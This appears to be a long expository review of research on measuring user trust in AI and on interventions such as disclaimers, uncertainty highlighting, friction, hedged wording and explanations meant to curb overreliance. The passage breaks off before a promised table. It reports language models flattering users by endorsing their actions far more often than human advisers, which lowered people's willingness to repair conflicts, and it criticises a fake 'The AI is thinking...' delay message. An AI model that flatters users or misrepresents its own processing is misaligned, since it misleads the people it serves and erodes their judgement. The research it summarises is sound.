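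More than half of publications on AI change the wording of the trust scale they use, for example from "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable". Few then check that the altered scale still measures trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) did so with 1,485 US adults in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and one machine performed well while the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

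Scharowski and colleagues found that a single attitude explained the pattern of answers poorly. Two attitudes, trust and distrust, explained it better, although one measure of misfit was still 0.103, well above the limit of 0.06 that they had adopted. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so people who scored high on one usually, but not always, scored low on the other. They advise researchers to report the two scores separately and never to combine them.

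Two very different users can have almost the same combined score. In an invented example, one woman uses a chatbot every day to write letters but checks every legal claim it makes, so she averages 6 on the trust statements and 6 on the distrust statements. Another has barely used a chatbot and has little reason to feel either way, so she averages 3 and 2. Their combined scores are 4.33 and 4.25, though the first is a careful user and the second has yet to form an opinion. A notice telling people to verify answers is meant to produce users like the first woman. If it succeeded by raising distrust without changing trust, the combined score would fall, wrongly indicating a loss of trust.

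Researchers have not settled whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread or skip over negatively worded statements, which can make one attitude look like two. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, favour separating trust from distrust but concede that researchers have seldom tested the idea. Still, reporting both scores has no drawback, and it lets readers see whether the two are opposites.

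The scale easily distinguished the good machines from the bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the one with the brown sky. A company comparing two versions of a page with the same chatbot needs to detect a much smaller difference, and this result doesn't show that the scale can do so. The participants only watched videos, with nothing at stake, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone would follow the machine's advice.

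Trust in chatbots is also hard to measure because they do many things. An operator rating an automatic controller is judging one machine doing one job, but someone rating "the AI" may be thinking of its poems, its legal advice, the company behind it or the last answer they read. Newer questionnaires divide trust more finely. The Trust in Automation questionnaire, for example, separates the system's competence and predictability from the developers' intentions and the person's general readiness to trust machines. The Situational Trust Scale measures trust in one particular situation, but in Scharowski and colleagues' study its scores correlated at 0.85 with the older scale's trust score, so it added little there.

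### How the questions affect the answers

Some researchers ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this AI?" Scharowski and colleagues advise against this for anything as complex as trust. One careless answer also matters more when there are no others to average it with. But long scales are impractical for tracking trust as it changes. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. The 12-statement scale would have required 360 ratings from each participant. A sensible compromise is to ask one short question repeatedly during the session and use the full scale at the end.

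A questionnaire given only at the end doesn't show how trust changed during the session. Trust rises and falls as people see a system succeed or fail, so a final rating of 4 could come from someone who felt the same throughout or from someone who began at 7 and then caught a bad error. Visser and colleagues recommend considering measurements before, during and after use. A rating taken before use also helps separate the effect of the session from the attitude people brought to it.

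Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, ask what trust scores mean. Nobody knows whether the step from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A person might give the same score to a self-driving car whose failure would make her late and one whose failure would kill her. If one design averages 5.2 and another 5.6, a designer learns that people trust the second more, but not whether the additional trust is warranted.

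Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Someone who has seen the notice "Verify this answer before you act on it" for half an hour, and is then asked how much she trusts the chatbot, can work out which answer would please the company. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because people in the control arm never see the notice that creates it.

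Behaviour is less susceptible to this, particularly when participants lose a bonus for following a wrong answer, but it can still be affected. Some of the programmers in the METR trial described below said they had used AI more than usual because they were in a study of AI. The company can reduce the problem by asking its trust questions after participants have made all their decisions, and by mixing them with questions about the page's layout and speed. It can then ask people what they thought the study was about, and see whether the difference in trust is larger among those who guessed correctly.

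### When reported trust tracks reliance

Reported trust sometimes matches behaviour. Visser and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which people used the automated systems they trusted and did not use the others. In a related study, operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, which is a reason to ask about self-confidence too. However, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The participants' confidence in the system came to match its reliability more closely, but their willingness to take its advice hardly changed.

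The best recent evidence that trust ratings correlate with reliance comes from *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, both with help from a simulated AI. The researchers took the problems on which a participant and the AI initially disagreed, grouped them by the participant's most recent trust rating, and calculated overreliance and underreliance for each rating. Across the three versions of the experiment, trust correlated at 0.50 to 0.78 with overreliance and at −0.90 to −0.74 with underreliance.

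Those correlations are large for psychology, but they describe averages. Suppose people with a trust rating of 0 follow 20% of wrong advice, and the figure rises by 4 percentage points with each step in trust, reaching 60% at a rating of 10. The 11 averages lie on a straight line, so they correlate perfectly with trust. But in any single decision a person either follows the advice or doesn't, and if each rating is equally common, the correlation across individual decisions is only 0.26.

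The ratings would barely help a developer predict those decisions. The best guess without the ratings is that every person will reject the wrong advice, which is mistaken 40% of the time. The best rule using the ratings is to predict that people will follow the advice if their rating is 8 or more, which is mistaken 37% of the time. Averaging removes nearly all the variation that makes individual decisions hard to predict.

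Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within one person. If some participants always report high trust and always follow the AI, while others do neither, the averages will rise with trust even if nobody's behaviour changes when their own trust does. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a generally distrustful person contributes a disproportionate share of the low-trust cases, and that results calculated for each person vary widely. They also tried to infer people's trust from their behaviour during the task, but could not accurately identify when it was low or high. This should have been easier if each person's behaviour closely followed their trust.

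The experiment's conditions probably also strengthened the link. After every problem, participants saw whether the AI had been right, whereas chatbot users seldom find out. Participants also stated their trust just before the next decision, and some may have wanted to act consistently with what they had said.

Doctors followed more of the AI's advice when they trusted it more, whether the advice was right or wrong. They accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. This fits Raees and Papangelis's conclusion that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A trust score can give a rough idea of how much a group relies on an AI,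 but not of whether it does so in the right cases.

### The programmers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about what an AI tool has done for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

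The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. With so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's interval runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the programmers were wrong to think AI had saved them time. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

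The programmers also reported the task times themselves, but noting how long a finished job took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. They had a good sense of which jobs were long, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged only the difference that AI made, which none of them could observe because nobody did the same task twice.

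Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output or doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, asked Nate Rush, who co-led the study, about this explanation, and he said it did not fully account for the gap.

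If a company asked programmers whether an approval step had slowed them down, they would remember every click on "approve" but be unaware of the hours they might have lost to a deleted file without the step.

The result may not apply to other programmers or newer tools, because these programmers knew their large, mature projects unusually well and the tools dated from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) explains that this trial ran into trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably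 made the problem worse.

In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning programmers and 4% less among the new ones, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data are the ones AI would have helped most. The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

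METR's belief that programmers had become faster by early 2026 is based partly on what participants said in conversation, the kind of evidence its first trial had shown to be unreliable. METR acknowledges this, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It now plans to try several methods, including shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and questionnaires combined with records of how people spend their time.

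Self-reported productivity gains have since grown larger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR report of November 2026 found that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over roughly the past year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. That doesn't refute the staff's estimate, because one person's output is different from a company's progress. But the estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it relies on the same unobservable comparison that the programmers got wrong.

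People who judge their own work correctly may still not see the problems it causes for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from Faros AI, a vendor whose software tracks the work of 22,000 programmers. Individuals were producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per programmer and the incidents per code change had grown several times faster. The data have no control group, so AI may not have caused all of these changes. A survey asking programmers about their own productivity would still have picked up the gain and missed the extra reviewing.

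Trials of safety interventions can also have METR's recruitment problem. If users can leave the trial arm that has a slow approval step, or take their urgent work to another tool, the people who remain to answer the questionnaire will be those who mind the step least. The company should also survey the people who leave, and record each departure as an outcome of the trial.

### Preferring the flattering answer

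People can misjudge advice on personal matters just as the programmers misjudged their speed, but the quality of advice can't be checked with a clock. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

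The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives detailed results for an experiment in which people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts. The table's middle column shows the estimated average rating for the first conflict without sycophancy, and the last column shows how much sycophancy changed ratings.

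| What participants rated | Without sycophancy | Change with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | 5.15 | −1.34 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 3.47 | +2.08 |
| Quality of the response | 4.87 | +0.63 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 4.19 | +0.82 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | 4.65 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the AI | 4.43 | +0.59 |

A company that measured only satisfaction, trust and intention to return would have released the sycophantic version. Thumbs-up ratings from live users have the same weakness, and this contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

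Confidence ratings were equally misleading. Participants became much surer that they were in the right, though the AI had no information about the conflict beyond what it had been told. When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether people who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time. They can't do this for a quarrel with a friend, so a rise in confidence doesn't show whether the AI helped or harmed the participant.

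All six rows of the table are questionnaire answers, including the two that revealed the problem. Participants' answers about what they intended to do about the conflict showed an effect that their opinions of the AI had hidden. These answers measure only intentions to apologise, though, and some participants might not have acted on them. Being less willing to apologise also isn't always bad, since a person who has been mistreated may be right to stand firm. A developer using this measure should therefore include some conflicts in which the user is at fault and some in which she isn't, and check that a less flattering model doesn't simply make everyone give in.

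### What to ask, and how to read the answers

The company could make its trust question easier to interpret by asking for a number it can check: "Of the next 20 answers, how many do you expect to be right?" Suppose the live chatbot gets 16 out of 20 right. If users expect 19 without the notice and 16 with it, the notice has corrected their expectations. If they expect 15 without it and 12 with it, the notice has made their underestimate worse. An ordinary trust scale would show only that trust fell in both cases.

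A rise in trust isn't necessarily good either. A polished explanation that raises users' expectations from 16 to 19 correct answers out of 20 has misled them, yet a team that equates higher trust with success would count it as an improvement. The developer needs to know how reliable the system is on the questions that users bring to it to judge whether a change in trust is good or bad. In the company's experiment, expectations should be compared with 10 out of 20, because half the prepared answers are wrong. Users with correct expectations may still rely on the system too much, since someone who expects 16 right answers may follow all 20.

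Questionnaires are the natural way to find out whether people will tolerate an intervention. A delay that prevents errors in a paid study won't protect users who switch it off at home, so the company should ask participants whether they would keep it on. Questionnaires are also needed to measure distress. Only the users of a companion chatbot can say whether a reminder that it isn't human made them feel lonelier. Researchers should look at the worst scores as well as the average, because an intervention could badly hurt a small group while most people feel nothing.

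Asking participants can also reveal reasons that their behaviour doesn't show. METR learned by asking programmers that they were withholding tasks, which logs would have missed because the tasks were never submitted. Becker and colleagues caution that they often asked participants pointed questions to explore their own theories, which may have influenced the replies, so an open question should come first. The company could show participants a wrong answer that they followed and ask what they were thinking at the time. Their replies could show whether the company needs to move or enlarge the notice because they never saw it, or make the official page clearer because they opened it but couldn't understand it.

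## Short experiments on warnings, uncertainty, explanations and friction

Most experiments on these interventions last a single session, in which paid participants answer questions with an AI's help. The easiest way to compare their results is to subtract the share of wrong advice that participants follow from the share of right advice that they follow. This difference should grow if an intervention improves participants' judgement.

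### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to one of four versions of a chatbot's advice. Each participant answered two law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). They did this before and after reading the advice, which was generated with GPT-4o.

The control group saw a recommendation and an explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer below the advice reminding them to verify it. A third saw words marked in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. On the reasoning questions, the advice paraphrased the option it supported, and on the jars it left out the final step of the calculation.

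The table shows the percentage of advice people followed, counting only advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if it was closer to the true number than the participant's own estimate, and as followed if the participant moved more than halfway towards it.

| Version of the advice | Reasoning, right advice | Reasoning, wrong advice | Jars, right advice | Jars, wrong advice |
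|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66 | 56 | 80 | 61 |
| Disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 74 | 53 |
| Highlighting | 52 | 38 | 80 | 58 |
| Answer withheld | 58 | 37 | 45 | 45 |

On the reasoning questions, the control group's gap was only 10 points. All three interventions made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but highlighting reduced how often they followed right advice by 14 points, nearly as much as the 18-point drop for wrong advice. Withholding the answer looked better on the reasoning questions, where the gap grew to 21 points, but it removed the gap on the jar task. Participants there had to finish the calculation to learn the AI's estimate, and many may have decided the answer wasn't worth the work.

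The disclaimer did best on the reasoning questions, with a gap of 27 points. It raised the appropriate reliance ratio, which compares how often people follow right and wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But neither of the two rates in the ratio changed significantly, and on the jars the ratio rose only from 1.32 to 1.38. The increase to 1.62 was also the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio with the control group's. Bo and colleagues tested each intervention once on the reasoning questions and at three thresholds on the jars.

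The p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, because two groups with the same 80% rate get a p-value of 0.5, whereas a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test would raise the disclaimer's p-value from 0.04 to roughly 0.08. The result justifies a larger trial of the disclaimer but is only weak support for releasing it.

None of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Across all four groups, accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 36% to 46% with the AI's advice. On the jars, the average error was 46% before the advice and 47% after it.

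Half the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong. With a more accurate chatbot, interventions that also make people reject right answers would do more harm. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and people follow right and wrong advice at the rates in the table. Highlighting would then stop them from following about four wrong answers, but also 11 right ones. Withholding the answer would stop them from following about four wrong answers and six right ones. The disclaimer would lead them to follow two fewer wrong answers and four more right ones, if its effect is real.

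Highlighting may have failed because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. In the sentence "The jar holds roughly 400 chickpeas", a model might give "roughly" a low probability only because "about" would fit equally well, and give the number a high probability even though it is wrong. Participants knew that the colours stood for uncertainty, but not how the researchers had measured it. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting reduced overreliance in information searches. Their experiment supports that finding but suggests that highlighting can also make people rely less on good advice. For code, they mention the alternative of highlighting the parts that a person is likely to have to edit.

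Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after reading the advice. On the reasoning questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones (p = 0.02 across all groups). This is a problem for any tool that relies on people to double-check when they feel unsure. When the groups were analyzed separately, the difference was significant only with highlighting, the intervention most directly meant to convey uncertainty. The disclaimer did better here too, since people gained less confidence when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice.

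All three interventions made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. The time people spent on the advice was a poor guide to how well they used it. In the jar task, withholding the answer nearly doubled that time relative to their first estimate, yet they could not tell good advice from bad. The disclaimer added hardly any time.

Participants may also have followed advice for a reason that real users don't have. They could earn one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct second answer. Someone torn between B and D could answer B before seeing the advice and D afterward, guaranteeing one bonus if either was right. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the payments may have encouraged this hedging. It would have led people in every group to follow both right and wrong advice more often, making differences between the groups harder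 to see.

### Friction

The main evidence for adding friction dates from before chatbots were common. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose which ingredients to replace in pictured meals, with suggestions from an AI. Cognitive forcing functions, a form of friction, reduced overreliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's suggestions did.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company choosing by user satisfaction would have picked a less effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so a forcing function may do the least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking about it.

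Later experiments have supported the finding that friction reduces overreliance, but they have also shown that it can make people follow good advice less. Bo and colleagues added friction by withholding the answer, and in the jar task this cut the share of correct advice people followed from 80% to 45%. (The paper's table lists this fall as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with its size and may be a misprint.) In *Thinking Twice*, by contrast, letting people answer first made them use good advice more.

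One response is to leave part of the reasoning to the user. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people partial explanations that they had to complete themselves, and reported less overreliance.

Another approach is to add friction only where it is likely to help. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) placed an extra button in front of the model's answers on certain topics. People opened those answers less often, and their own accuracy hardly changed. But they also behaved differently on topics without the button. A developer who adds a delay to a chatbot's medical answers should therefore check whether it changes how people use the chatbot's answers about other topics, such as cooking.

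*Adjust for Trust* tested friction that depended on the user's latest trust rating. If users rated their trust above 8 out of 10, the page showed the AI's next answer, asked them to consider it carefully and made them wait ten seconds before deciding. These pauses reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

When trust was below 5, the researchers tried a different delay. They displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer appeared, hoping that people would take the answer more seriously. The message made little difference. It was also untrue, because the AI did no further thinking, and a company that used it would be trying to raise trust by misleading people about its product.

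The two results don't show whether a delay works better before or after the answer, because each delay appeared at a different level of trust. To find out, researchers would have to test both positions with the same users.

### Uncertain wording

Hedged answers can show users what to doubt without making them wait. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of these people saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, although some overreliance remained.

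Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This is some evidence for first-person wording, but one wording can reach significance and the other miss it even if the true difference between them is small. A developer choosing between them would need a direct comparison.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after each of several dozen opening phrases. Its results cast some doubt on how important first-person wording is.

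| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The impersonal phrase in the second row deterred people as much as the personal one above it. Both contain "maybe", which could account for most of the effect. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests each phrase received only 25 responses, so the ranking of neighbouring phrases is unreliable. But the difference between "maybe" and "certain" is far too large to be due to chance.

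Because people react so strongly to expressions of doubt, the model should express doubt mainly about answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people follow 68% of its plain answers and 4% of those that begin "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If it never expresses doubt, they will follow about 54 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

Suppose the model expresses doubt about 25 answers. If 15 of them are among the 20 wrong ones, people will follow 48 right answers and four wrong ones, which is a good trade-off in most settings. If the model picks the 25 answers at random, people will follow 42 right answers and ten wrong ones, or 52% of each. The wording will have made people warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong.

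A developer should first check how well the model's uncertainty matches its errors, which doesn't require users, and then test with users how much each phrase changes what people do. A phrase such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" may be too strong for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, since nearly everyone would reject the answer. Those who then look it up lose a few minutes, but falling back on a guess may leave people worse off.

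### Explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations of an AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Researchers had hoped for years that explanations would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the paper's law-school experiment.

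Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but made little difference when it was easy.

The researchers explain the results by comparing the effort of checking an answer with the benefit to the person. Suppose checking takes effort c, the AI's answer has probability p of being wrong, and avoiding a mistake is worth V. A person should check if p × V is greater than c. An explanation reduces overreliance if it brings c below p × V. Tracing a marked route through a hard maze takes far less effort than solving the maze, so the explanation helps. An easy maze takes so little effort to solve that an explanation saves almost none.

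This theory can reconcile the two findings. To check a fluent explanation of why option B follows from a passage, a reader still has to work through the passage herself. The explanation saves her little effort, but it makes B sound more plausible. The theory also predicts that people will check more when more is at stake, and in one of the maze experiments a larger bonus did reduce overreliance. In the jar task, withholding the AI's estimate meant that using the advice took more effort, and people used less of it, whether it was good or bad.

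Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's explanations with 308 participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They confirmed the earlier warning that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both features made errors easier to detect, as the theory would predict, though only sources would be reasonable for a developer to add.

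Srinivasan and Thomason varied an AI's explanations according to how much each user trusted it. When a user's trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For example, a doctor with high trust might read that the patient probably had bronchitis but that some of the symptoms could suggest a different diagnosis.

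The supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when it was high, depending on the task and the AI. Showing an explanation every time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation, perhaps because they stopped reading them closely.

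When the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, people with low or high trust made 68% of their decisions correctly with the adaptive explanations and 58% without them. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 17 percentage points to 32, so the explanations seem to have improved people's judgement and not just changed how much they relied on the AI.

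These results have several limitations. Each group contained only 30 people, or 20 in the experiments with doctors. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait to encourage reading, which could account for some of the benefit. Most of the evidence comes from comparing decisions that people made at low or high trust, but an explanation can change trust. If supporting explanations quickly restored trust among people who had doubted the AI for trivial reasons, the remaining low-trust decisions in that group would come from a different sort of person than those in the control group.

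Comparing every decision in each group avoids this problem. In that comparison, the adaptive explanations still did better in nearly all cases, but the benefits of the counter-explanations were smaller. The researchers did not test the overall differences for significance.

Adaptive explanations are also not yet ready for use in products. They depended on people rating their trust after every question, and attempts to infer trust from behaviour were too inaccurate to replace the ratings. If a system can detect when a user trusts it too little, a company could also use that information to sell her something. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

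### Telling writers about an AI's values

A warning can describe a particular bias instead of the general possibility of error. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request to a boss for leave, while GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences. Some first saw bar charts of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey on topics such as family, religion and trust.

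The AI's share of the final text was 36% among people who didn't see the charts and 24% among those who saw them first. On average, the three versions of the intervention reduced the AI's share by a fifth, but only this version had a significant effect. The other two, in which people answered the value questions themselves before seeing the AI's answers, reduced it by less. The researchers had expected the best results from one of these two, which displayed the participant's values beside the AI's.

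The order of the tasks may also explain the result. The control group answered the 15 questions before writing, while the one successful group answered them afterwards. People who have just completed a survey may be more tired and more willing to accept suggestions. If so, some of the 12-point difference would be due to the survey rather than the charts. The group that answered the survey and then saw the AI's values is the fairer comparison for the control group, and its reduction was not significant. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's two texts as if two people had written them, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

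The effect was similar in both countries. Without an intervention, the AI wrote 51% of the Indian participants' text and 22% of the Americans'. The successful version reduced these shares to 36% and 11%. Texts written with that version also resembled one another less and included more personal details, such as a family's Christmas pyjamas. Texts from the other two intervention groups resembled one another more than the control group's did.

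The charts seem to have discouraged participants from using the AI in general. Most of the suggestions they saw were neutral on the values in the charts, so rejecting them did little to keep those values out of the text. Using less AI may be a good outcome in itself when someone is writing about a favourite holiday, but it may not be when a person who struggles with written English needs to ask for leave.

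Gao and colleagues also found that people used less of the AI's text when their social values differed more from those in the charts. They examined this only among people who had received an intervention, so it is unclear whether the charts caused the difference. People with unusual values might find the suggestions less useful even without the charts.

### What the tally of results conceals

Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive, five negative and six null effects of these interventions on appropriate reliance. The count suggests that the interventions are unreliable, but their odds of success are harder to state because of what the review includes under each heading.

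Some of the review's negative entries, such as task difficulty and people's knowledge of the subject, are not interventions, and a developer can't remove them by redesigning a page. Another entry, a poor first impression of the AI, comes from an intervention. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had participants debug an AI system in the hope that they would learn when to rely on it. Participants relied on it less afterwards, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early.

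The positive entries are mixed too. They include cognitive forcing, logic-style explanations, the maze experiments and second opinions. But *Does More Advice Help?* found that always showing a second opinion increased underreliance, while people did better in some cases when they could choose whether to ask for one. Counting this as a success for second opinions in general would hide that difference.

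The null entries are more consistent. They are explanations that point to similar examples or important features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. This fits the theory that people ignore an explanation if it doesn't make the answer easier to check. It also fits Bo and colleagues' experiment, in which highlighting reduced use without clearly improving judgement.

The interventions with the best evidence of improving judgement give users information about the particular answer. A hedge helps if the model is more likely to be wrong where it hedges, and a source helps if users can open it and find the error. A counter-explanation gives them a specific alternative to consider. General friction can only make users think harder, which helps if they already know enough to spot the mistake. Otherwise, they will probably just follow less advice.

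Highlighting was specific to each answer, but its signal was poor, so specificity alone isn't enough. A warning may also help without being specific. The disclaimer was the same under every answer, yet people who saw it seemed to judge the advice better on the reasoning questions. They already had all the information they needed to check the reasoning, whereas a shop owner reading the same disclaimer under an answer about city law would have to look elsewhere.

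For some tools, reducing use may be enough. If the AI is often wrong and mistakes are serious, a company could reasonably accept an intervention that reduces the use of good and bad advice equally. It should then describe the result as less use, because calling it better reliance would encourage others to copy the intervention where the AI is usually right.

### What a session of minutes cannot show

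The median participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished in under ten minutes and saw the intervention four times. A regular chatbot user might see a disclaimer that often in a single morning. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore it, and suggest that it may suit new or occasional users best.

Participants also knew that they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. The researchers asked them not to consult outside sources, so that outside information wouldn't affect the results, and participants couldn't ask the chatbot follow-up questions. Real users can do both, and a warning may help them mainly by prompting them to do so. A short experiment with fixed advice could therefore underestimate or overestimate the benefit of a disclaimer.

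Participants are often poorly matched to their tasks. In about half of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, the researchers acknowledge that using laypeople or unfamiliar tasks limits their findings. A crowdworker estimating jellybeans has no relevant expertise and little reason to care. An accountant checking an AI's treatment of a client's expenses has the expertise and a reason to care, so she might find a delay unnecessary or use it to catch an error that a crowdworker would miss. The experiments with doctors in *Adjust for Trust* are an exception, but the patients were invented and the doctors earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct diagnosis.

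Most of the tasks also had one correct answer. Gao and colleagues' writing experiment is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it couldn't measure whether participants rejected the right suggestions.

The 2026 experiments with writers and with adaptive explanations used older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024. People probably still find it about as hard to check a plausible paragraph, but a model that makes fewer and subtler errors would change how often checking is worthwhile. The 2021 finding that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong answers has held up with language models, so it would be unwise to assume that better-written explanations have solved the problem.

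Practice could also change the ranking of the interventions. Participants who saw highlighting had only a few minutes to learn what the colours meant, and Bo and colleagues suggest that people might interpret them better with training. After a month, a user might have learned to check red numbers and ignore red adjectives, but stopped noticing the disclaimer.

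## Experiments lasting days or weeks and effects after the AI is removed

Most experiments on AI advice end while participants still have the AI. These experiments can show that people solve more problems with the AI's help, but not whether they have become worse at solving problems alone. People may also come to depend on a chatbot or see less of their friends, but neither can happen in a ten-minute session.

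Researchers look for lost skill by testing people after taking the AI away, preferably with a similar test at the start for comparison. To study dependence and loneliness, they randomly assign people to weeks of chatbot use and survey them repeatedly. If people already use AI every day, researchers can instead pay a randomly chosen group to stop.

### Skill and persistence without the AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Two used 11 or 12 fraction problems, and the third used five reading questions like those in the SAT, a US college entrance exam. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the control group worked without AI. For the fractions, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers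 then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final questions, which they could answer or skip.

In all three experiments, people did better than the control group while they had the AI and worse once it was gone. The table gives percentages for the final questions.

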